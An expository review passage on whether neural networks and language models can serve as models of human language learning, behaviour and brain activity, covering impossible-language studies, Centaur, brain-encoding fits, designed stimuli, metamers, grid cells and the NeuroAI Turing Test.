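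Shah and colleagues add that surprisal calculated from a network's middle layers sometimes fits human data better than surprisal from its final output, so the poor fit of large models may depend partly on which layer researchers use. Other studies use different links between models and people. They compare the distance between a model's activations for two items with how similar people find those items, the model's direct answers with people's answers to the same questions, or the length of its written reasoning with people's response times. Each link has its own weakness. For example, written reasoning can misrepresent what led the model to its answer. Shah and colleagues recommend using several links and trusting a result more if it holds across them.

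### What a network can prove about learning

Some arguments about the human mind depend only on what is possible. Children come to follow rules of grammar for which they seem to hear little or no evidence. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous, no learner without some built-in grammar could work out these rules from what children hear, so children must have some built-in grammar.

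The premise covers every possible learner, so a single network without built-in grammar that learned such a rule from the evidence children get would refute it, even if the network worked nothing like a child. Its success would not show that children learn the rule in the same way, or that they have no innate grammar, since they might have one without strictly needing it. A network's failure would prove even less, because another network might succeed.

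Experiments on English questions illustrate both points. To turn "The boy who has left can sing" into a question, English speakers move "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb. A learner who had met only simple sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Has the boy who left can sing?" A 2018 study described in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. The first result had looked like evidence that the data were insufficient, but the same data were enough for a learner with another objective.

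A network offered as a counterexample also has to learn from no more language than a child hears. Large commercial models train on far more. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) estimates that children between three and five are exposed to roughly 10 to 50 million words, a range that earlier experiments had mostly skipped. The study's design calls for training networks on this much text and controlling whether it contains direct examples of the rule. Training without the examples matters most, because the argument concerns rules that children supposedly learn without hearing any. A network trained only on text lacks the sights and social contact that help a child, which would make its success more impressive. But its words come already separated, while a child has to find them in a stream of sound.

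Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, applies similar reasoning to learning in general. Associationism is the view that people learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. Critics long held that such a mechanism was too limited to explain human abilities, and as late as 2002 one of them wrote that networks had succeeded mostly at recognizing patterns. Networks that learn by small corrections now use language and beat people at Go, so this objection has failed. Rothschild leaves it to developmental psychology and neuroscience to determine whether people learn this way. He also stresses that the networks' success depends heavily on architectures that the associationists never imagined.

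The linguist Philip Resnik uses a thought experiment to question the step from what could happen to what does happen. In it, aliens learn human language by reading everything ever written, and we can examine their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect the mechanisms inside them to correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald expect more in common, but they also argue that differences would be instructive. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echoes, so a dolphin scientist who examined a shark would learn that hunting doesn't require echoes. On this view, a language model mainly provides hypotheses about people, which researchers then have to test on people.

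### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors made a different argument against language models. They held that people can naturally learn only certain kinds of languages, while language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. A model that learned as people do would struggle with the impossible ones, so they concluded that language models don't learn as people do. The argument is valid, but its premises are disputed.

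Chomsky's article cited a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned to match verbs with subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on a transformer. They took a collection of English text with roughly as many words as a child hears, altered its sentences in several ways, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each altered version, with five seeds per language. In one language they shuffled every sentence at random. In another they used a fixed scramble for each sentence length, so that all five-token sentences were reordered in the same way. In others they reversed part or all of each sentence, or moved the marker for the verb's number and tense four words along, so that learners would have to count.

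Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Models trained on English, or on control versions very close to it, reached lower perplexities in fewer steps than those trained on the impossible languages. The researchers concluded that the results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim.

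Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. Any learner would struggle with a random shuffle, which has no order to learn, and with a separate scramble for every sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. The models learned several of the other impossible languages almost as well as English. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model is refuted as a model of human learning if it easily learns even one impossible language, and that its difficulty with the hard ones doesn't count in its favour.

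Later measurements help separate these claims. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity on altered English and a matching unaltered version, for GPT-2 and much larger Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) models.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
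| Fixed scramble for each sentence length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Verb marker moved four words along | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Everything after a random point reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |

Reversing the whole sentence raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%, but the rule that requires counting words was clearly harder for the model to learn. Models therefore don't learn all languages with equal ease, though Bowers and Mitchell are right that GPT-2 learns reversed English almost as easily as English.

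Jia and colleagues infer that larger models master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they fine-tuned the larger models, which had already trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. These models only had to learn how the altered sentences related to a language they knew, like an English speaker learning Pig Latin. Among the Qwen models, which all had this advantage, the penalty for fixed scrambles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. The result is therefore poor evidence about learning an impossible language from scratch.

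Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 from scratch and extended the method from English to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-2 learned most languages and their altered versions about equally well, and sometimes learned the altered version better. Its perplexities also didn't separate possible languages as a group from impossible ones, because they varied far more between, say, Finnish and Italian than between Italian and altered Italian. The reported computing time implies a single run for each version of each language, so the seed could explain individual gaps, but it is less likely to explain a pattern that recurs across nine languages.

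The other premise, that people can't learn these languages, is also open to doubt. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite purpose, because the two kinds of language activated different brain regions. Whether people treat impossible languages differently thus depends on whether researchers measure accuracy or brain activity, just as the conclusion about a language model can depend on the link. The accuracy result weakens any argument that compares only learning curves, since people's curves might not differ between the languages either.

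Researchers also have no agreed list of impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of such languages arbitrary because it doesn't specify how many rules of each kind a language breaks. Rare languages are easier to identify than impossible ones, and according to *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), models usually learn common patterns more easily than rare ones. But a pattern may be common because it makes communication efficient or because of historical accident, so this finding doesn't show that models and children have the same learning biases.

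A model might also score equally well on possible and impossible languages but learn them by different mechanisms, as *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) suggests. Kallini and colleagues examined their models with causal abstraction, which tests an algorithm against a network by swapping activations. They found that the models handled the counting rules with modular mechanisms like those expected for a natural rule. For these languages, there is no sign that the models process the unnatural rules differently from natural ones.

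Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored Kallini and colleagues' study, now put less weight on whether a model passes or fails and ask which biases make some languages easier to learn than others. One candidate is information locality, a preference for languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Scrambling a sentence separates these words while reversing it keeps them close, which would explain much of the table. The same preference could also help human learners, but experiments on models can't establish that.

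### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur, a model of human behaviour that covers decisions, memory and learning as well as language. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session in plain English, with the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose, and trained the model to predict the choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than the specialized models that psychologists had written for individual experiments, and it also predicted behaviour in tasks that were new to it.

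*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that such a system models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that have nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related objection using the two-step task, in which a person chooses between options A and B. Each usually leads to its own second-stage options but occasionally leads to the other's. Suppose a person chooses A, one of these rare switches occurs, and they receive a reward. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will pick A again, but someone who has learned where each option usually leads will pick B, because it is more likely to lead back to the reward. Centaur reproduced the human mixture of both strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the second requires.

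The objection shows that a matching distribution of choices does not establish that Centaur plans. Centaur may still plan, because training can produce a planning mechanism that nobody wrote in. Finding out would require intervening on the network, for example by changing an activation that seems to represent the layout and checking whether the predicted choice changes as planning requires.

Other critics suspected that Centaur relies on a shortcut. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict the next choice from the previous ones without using information about the task. Two 2025 studies of four experiments each, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the history of choices.

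Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test more widely, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data and 27 experiments. They removed parts of the prompts in stages and measured how much of the models' predictive ability remained:

R = (ln k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two answers, guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so if the loss is 0.49 with the full prompt and 0.59 with the reduced one, R is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. R averaged 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape", and to −0.26 when only minimal instructions and the choices remained. The models therefore depended heavily on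 the content of the experiments, and the shortcut that Xie and Zhu had found in a few tasks was not typical.

However, a well-calibrated model that merely lost information should do no worse than guessing. Since some values are negative, the altered prompts must also have misled the models, much as zero ablation can mislead the later layers of a network. Some of the apparent reliance on content may therefore be a reaction to strange prompts. Training a separate model on choice histories alone would give a cleaner measure of how well they predict behaviour. The small loss from removing the instructions also remains a problem for the view that these models do the tasks as people do, although the later trials often make the task clear.

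In a second check, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people had picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In the other, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This test is more diagnostic than overall accuracy because a model that always relied on the sequence, or always ignored it, would fail in one of the two experiments.

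Model size mattered little on familiar experiments. With suitable fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to a noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness in people's choices allows. If so, such models can be useful without being theories of the mind. For example, if a psychologist's theory predicts choices with a loss of 0.60 and a Centaur-like model has a loss of 0.51, then behaviour in the experiment has some regularity that the theory misses. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a method that uses this gap to revise a readable model of one task, step by step, until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. Psychologists can then take their explanation from the readable model and test it against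 rivals in new experiments.

The ceiling is reliable only for experiments like those in the training data. On 18 new experiments, the eight models' losses ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on the familiar ones, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned on human choices predicted the new experiments better than the best model without this fine-tuning. The choice of starting model also matters. Oh and Gobet used models that had not been trained as assistants, because Binz and colleagues reported in 2026 that assistant training makes language models less like people.

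## From artificial networks to the brain

Centaur can match people's choices without working as people do. Neuroscientists can compare more than behaviour, because they can record brain activity while a person or an animal sees a picture, or while a person reads a sentence. They then give a network the same picture or sentence and compare its activations with the recordings. But a network's units don't correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers first have to fit a mapping between the activations and the recordings, and the fitting can produce much of the match.

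### Fitting activations to recordings

The usual method, linear mapping, predicts a recorded response as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

predicted response = c + w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + wn × an

Here a1 to an are the activations of the layer's n units for one stimulus. The researchers use regression to estimate the constant c and the weights w from the responses to some of the stimuli, then test the formula on the rest.

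Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied this method to the human language network, a group of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The researchers averaged the responses across regions and people to get one number per sentence, then used regression to predict that number from a middle layer of GPT2-XL. The layer has 1,600 units, so the regression has more weights than there are sentences and could reproduce every response exactly, including the noise. They therefore penalized large weights and tested the regression on sentences it had not been fitted to. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38.

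The scanner's measurements are noisy and people differ, which put the noise ceiling at 0.56. The network's score was about two-thirds of that.

Representational similarity analysis compares the brain and the network without using the weights. For every pair of stimuli, the neuroscientist calculates how different the two patterns of activity are in the brain and how different they are in the network, then compares the two tables of differences. The tables agree if, for example, the brain and the network each respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a chair.

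The result depends on how the researcher measures the difference between responses. Suppose two units respond to three pictures with the values (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 1). The cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the patterns, is 0 between the first and second pictures and 0.2 between the first and third. The straight-line distances are 2.24 and 1.41, so the first picture is most like the second by cosine distance but most like the third by straight-line distance. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari list five such measures in use and report that researchers don't usually justify their choice carefully, although it can change the conclusion about the same two systems.

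### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A good fit doesn't prove a shared mechanism, just as matching behaviour doesn't, because quite different systems can fit well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, by Storrs and colleagues (2021), compares networks of different designs with activity in a high-level visual area. According to Grujičić and Illari, its results don't show that networks do better with more layers, or with about as many layers as the brain's visual system. Tuckute and colleagues also got good predictions when they replaced GPT2-XL, which processes each word using only the words before it, with BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides. This check showed, as intended, that their predictions didn't depend on one model, but it also means that we can't tell from the predictions which way of processing a sentence is closer to the brain's.

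The regression weights are a further difficulty. Grujičić and Illari point out that the regression builds an artificial neuron out of many units, and the network itself may not use the information the regression combines. Classifiers trained on activations have the same weakness.

Part of a fit may also have a much simpler explanation than a shared mechanism. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences in Tuckute and colleagues' study, the less probable a sentence was according to GPT2-XL, the stronger the brain's response to it (r = −0.30). When the researchers later tested their full formula on new people, its predictions for the same sentences correlated with the responses at 0.30. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different numbers of people, but they suggest that much of the formula's success could come from how surprising a sentence is, which any good language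 model can estimate.

Surprisal from larger language models predicts human reading times less accurately, but *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models' activations match brain recordings better. Whether larger models are more humanlike therefore depends on which model quantity researchers compare with which human measure.

### Designing stimuli on the network and trying them on the brain

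Researchers can set a harder test by using the fitted network to find new stimuli. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes how they fit the network to an animal's responses to natural images, use it to create images that should produce a particular response, and show these to the animal. Because these images are unlike those used for fitting, a formula that merely captured regularities in natural photographs is likely to fail to predict the responses.

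*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a network to control neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. The researchers fitted the network to the firing of individual V4 sites, then had a program adjust an image until the network predicted the response they wanted. They tried to push a site above its highest response to natural images and, separately, to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The first succeeded 68% of the time and the second 76%, against 1% expected by chance. The second result is probably more informative, because an image with strong contrast might excite many neurons at once, whereas activating one site alone requires the network to capture how neighbouring sites differ.

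Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to language. They used their formula to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They chose 250 that it predicted would excite the language network most, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 that it predicted would excite it least, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new participants then read these sentences mixed in with the 1,000 ordinary ones. The language network's response was 85.7% higher for the first group than for the ordinary sentences, and 97.5% lower for the second.

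The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of one type, the increase was only 12.9% and the decrease 56.6%. In a third experiment, with two participants, a program altered sentences to raise or lower the predicted response. The sentences altered to raise the response increased it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not reduce it, probably because many of the altered sentences read like lists of words and the formula had never been fitted to sentences like these.

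In the main experiment, the predictions for single sentences correlated with the measured responses at 0.43, and the highest obtainable correlation was 0.62. Tuckute and colleagues describe this as 69.4% of that maximum. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance explained, which is 18% for the formula, about half of the possible 38%.

Control images can show whether the network found something specific. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes an experiment in which a network generated the image that should excite a neuron most, along with a varied set of images that should excite it nearly as much. As controls, the researchers altered the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. The controls produced only about 55% of the response that the varied images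 did. The network had therefore identified which changes the neurons tolerate, although the difference was statistically significant for only 20.8% of neurons after correction for the number of tests.

Designed stimuli can also reveal differences between networks that don't show up with ordinary images. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard network with one trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. Both were fitted to a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and predicted its responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each network to strengthen or weaken, in steps, the features it linked to a neuron, and showed the altered images to the same monkey the next day. Firing followed the steps closely for the resistant network's images and much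 less closely for the standard network's. The resistant network had mostly changed outlines, such as the curves of a face, while the standard one had changed textures, such as fur.

Faces and fur often occur together in photographs of animals, so a network that relies on either can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to faces. The drug networks had the same problem with the dose and the nurse's chart. Images designed to vary faces and fur separately provide evidence that natural images rarely do.

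### A network trained on the mouse brain

The networks in these monkey and human studies had learned another task, such as recognizing objects or predicting words, before researchers fitted them to brain recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) instead trained a network directly on more than 900 minutes of recorded activity from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the main part of the network and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

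The score was the correlation between predictions and recordings, divided by the noise ceiling. The shared network scored above 0.65 on new videos with less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, while networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. It also did better on stimuli it had never been trained on, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches.

Wang and colleagues then ran the same experiment on three mice and the corresponding networks, showing them moving patterns and working out which orientation each neuron preferred. For the 11% of neurons that were most sharply tuned in the network, the preferred orientations in network and animal differed by a median of 4°. For a broader group of 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7°.

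This supports running some experiments on the network in place of the mouse, at least for stimuli and properties like those tested. The researchers checked the inference neuron by neuron, so it doesn't rest on a general claim that networks resemble brains. The result is weaker evidence about why the neurons have these preferences, because a network can learn to copy recordings without containing the same circuit. Wang and colleagues did find that the numbers linking each neuron to the network could be used to predict which of 11 anatomical types it was, with 32% accuracy against 9% by chance. This suggests that the fit captured something about the neurons beyond their responses, but it is a correlation. The model also covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that watched passively.

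Bashivan and colleagues found images that drive particular sites in V4. They regard the ability to control a system as an important test of understanding it, though they accept that there are other kinds of understanding. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the result is progress in prediction and control but not yet an explanation. To explain how a brain recognizes objects, neuroscientists have to divide it into parts, divide the task into operations, and work out which part performs which operation. Bashivan and colleagues didn't establish what the V4 sites contribute to recognition. Sexton and Love later inserted brain data into a layer of a network and checked whether the network could still do its task. Grujičić and Illari find that the two approaches suggest conflicting assignments of operations to parts, which leaves the mechanism undetermined.

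### Stimuli that a network can't tell apart

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour, and vision scientists call such pairs metamers. A network has metamers too, because its layers discard information. A unit that adds its two inputs gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), so later units that receive only this sum respond identically to both.

In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues published a study of metamers in networks for vision and hearing. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. The network then treated the two as the same. When the researchers matched activations in the late layers, people often couldn't recognize the adjusted stimulus at all. Changes to the networks' design and training made these stimuli easier to recognize but didn't eliminate the problem.

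Metamers, which are different stimuli that produce identical activations in a layer, provide a much stricter test than linear mapping. Any weighted sum of the activations is the same for both stimuli, so no choice of weights can correct a wrong prediction. A network whose late layers matched the late stages of a person's visual system shouldn't produce metamers that the person finds meaningless. The comparison could still be partly at fault, because people's judgments may draw on brain areas that the layer was never meant to represent.

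Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, note that networks that share invariances (changes in the stimulus that leave the response the same) with other networks are also more likely to share them with people. So a metamer that a second network can also recognize is more likely to be recognizable to people.

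### Grid cells

Grid cells in a rat's entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, fire whenever the animal reaches any point on a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained networks to keep track of position from speed and direction, and found units with similar lattices. The similarity suggested that animals might have grid cells because a grid is a good way to track position.

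Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this in 2022 after training networks with a wide range of designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on particular choices, especially how the researchers encoded the position the network had to report. Supporters replied that mathematical theory already predicted which choices would produce grids, so it was no surprise that the other networks lacked them.

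Both sides can be right about the networks. If grids appear only when position is encoded in a certain way, the task alone doesn't explain them, and the explanation also needs evidence that the animal's brain uses a similar encoding. A network with grids proves that training can produce them, but showing that they arose in animals for the same reason takes further evidence. The weak point in that argument is the set of choices that produced the grids, because researchers already knew what they hoped to see when they made those choices.

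A good overall fit doesn't settle the question either. According to Feather and colleagues, the best networks predict recordings from this region in rodents nearly as well as one animal's recordings predict another's, while models containing only grid cells do worse.

### Simulated lesions

Neurologists have learned much about the brain from the effects of injury, and ablating part of a network looks like the same experiment. In a 2024 study of 18 language models, Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and others adapted the method neuroscientists use to locate each person's language network, picking out the units that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Ablating these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, while ablating random units did not.

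Damage to the human language network also impairs language, so the two results agree. But the agreement is coarse, because a network whose language units worked nothing like the brain's would probably also do badly at language without them. A more demanding test would be whether other abilities survive the damage, since some people with severe aphasia can still reason well without words. This is hard to check in a language model because its input and output are all text. Roll and colleagues' damaged models failed a more specific test, which looked for the classical aphasia syndromes.

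Brains and artificial networks also compensate for damage differently. A patient who recovers some speech does so over weeks or months, as the brain changes, whereas a network's self-repair happens within a single run. A mild deficit can therefore have a different cause in a patient than in a network.

Other comparisons with aphasia use no ablation. *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* compares the internal activity of four language models with resting brain activity in people. It measures the models after they have produced an answer and assumes that this state is comparable to a brain at rest. The comparison depends on that assumption because a network computes nothing between inputs.

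### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Feather and colleagues propose a stricter standard for models of the brain, which they call the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than two brains differ from each other.

A researcher chooses a measure of difference and uses it to calculate the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test doesn't distinguish the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. The researcher may apply the test to a single brain region, but a model of the whole organism also has to match the organism's behaviour.

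Comparing a model with another animal's brain mainly gives a better standard for judging the model. Researchers often compare a model's score with how well an animal's responses predict the same animal's responses on another occasion. If that figure is 0.8 and a model scores 0.54, the model seems to have reached 68% of the maximum. But if another animal's brain scores only 0.6, the model has reached 90% of what a real brain achieves. Feather and colleagues report figures of around 90% for standard tests on IT cortex in macaques and on the visual cortex of mice, and infer that these tests can no longer separate good models from better ones. Models remain far behind in part of the macaque frontal cortex, and also fall short in hearing and language.

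The statistical rule is weaker than the yardstick, because a model passes when the test finds no significant difference, and small studies often fail to find one. Suppose a researcher has three animals and a symmetrical measure, which gives three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals. Even if all the model's distances are larger, a two-sided rank test gives p = 0.1, because that ordering and its reverse make up 2 of the 20 possible orderings. No model could therefore fail this part of the test at the usual threshold of 0.05. The result would depend entirely on the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger, and the definition doesn't specify which statistic to use for that. Feather and colleagues accept that small datasets can make the test too easy, and recommend collecting more data and repeating the test on new stimuli.

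Feather and colleagues also let the researcher choose the measure, so the same model can pass under one and fail under another. They defend this as flexibility and recommend using several measures. Critics worry that researchers will tune models to the score. Feather and colleagues reply that scores haven't risen steadily as models developed, and that the largest gains came from real advances in AI.

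Even a model that clearly passes the test is weaker evidence about a macaque than another macaque is. Two macaques share ancestry and development, so a neuroscientist can expect them to be alike in ways she hasn't measured, much as Rutherford could with gold. She can't assume this of a network that matches the measured responses equally well, so the second macaque is still the safer guide to how the first will respond to an unfamiliar kind of image. The test is therefore useful for ruling models out and for finding benchmarks that are no longer informative. When a model passes, it is worth trying the designed images and metamers that might expose a difference.

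### Testing neuroscience on networks

Neuroscientists can also use artificial networks to test their methods of analysis, even if they don't claim that the networks resemble brains. Nobody knows the full wiring of a brain, so nobody can check whether a method has found the right mechanism there. Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, so they can analyze it as if it were a brain and compare the result with the network's actual mechanism.

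In 2023, Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung tested the methods used to choose between models of the brain. They replaced the brain recordings with recordings from a network whose architecture they knew, and checked whether linear regression and a common similarity measure would identify that architecture among several candidates. The methods' success varied a good deal and depended partly on the images used. This is direct evidence that the model with the better score doesn't always have the right architecture.

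In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a similar check on a simulated computer chip whose wiring was fully known. They disabled its transistors one at a time and tested the chip on three video games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that those transistors were specialized for that game, though they performed simple operations that the game happened to need.

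These conclusions are better supported than most claims about brains drawn from networks, because they concern the method, and the researchers know what it should find in the network. If neuroscientists trust a method to find the design of any large system of connected units, one network on which it fails is a counterexample, even if that network is very unlike a brain. Anyone who still wants to use the method on brains has to explain why brains would be easier to analyse. There is little reason to expect this, because brains are noisier and recordings cover only a small fraction of their neurons.

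A success is harder to interpret, because a method that finds the right answer in a small network might still fail in a brain, where neurons differ in type, connections keep changing and chemical signals spread between cells. To argue that the method will work there, a neuroscientist again needs evidence that the network and the brain are alike in the ways that matter to it.
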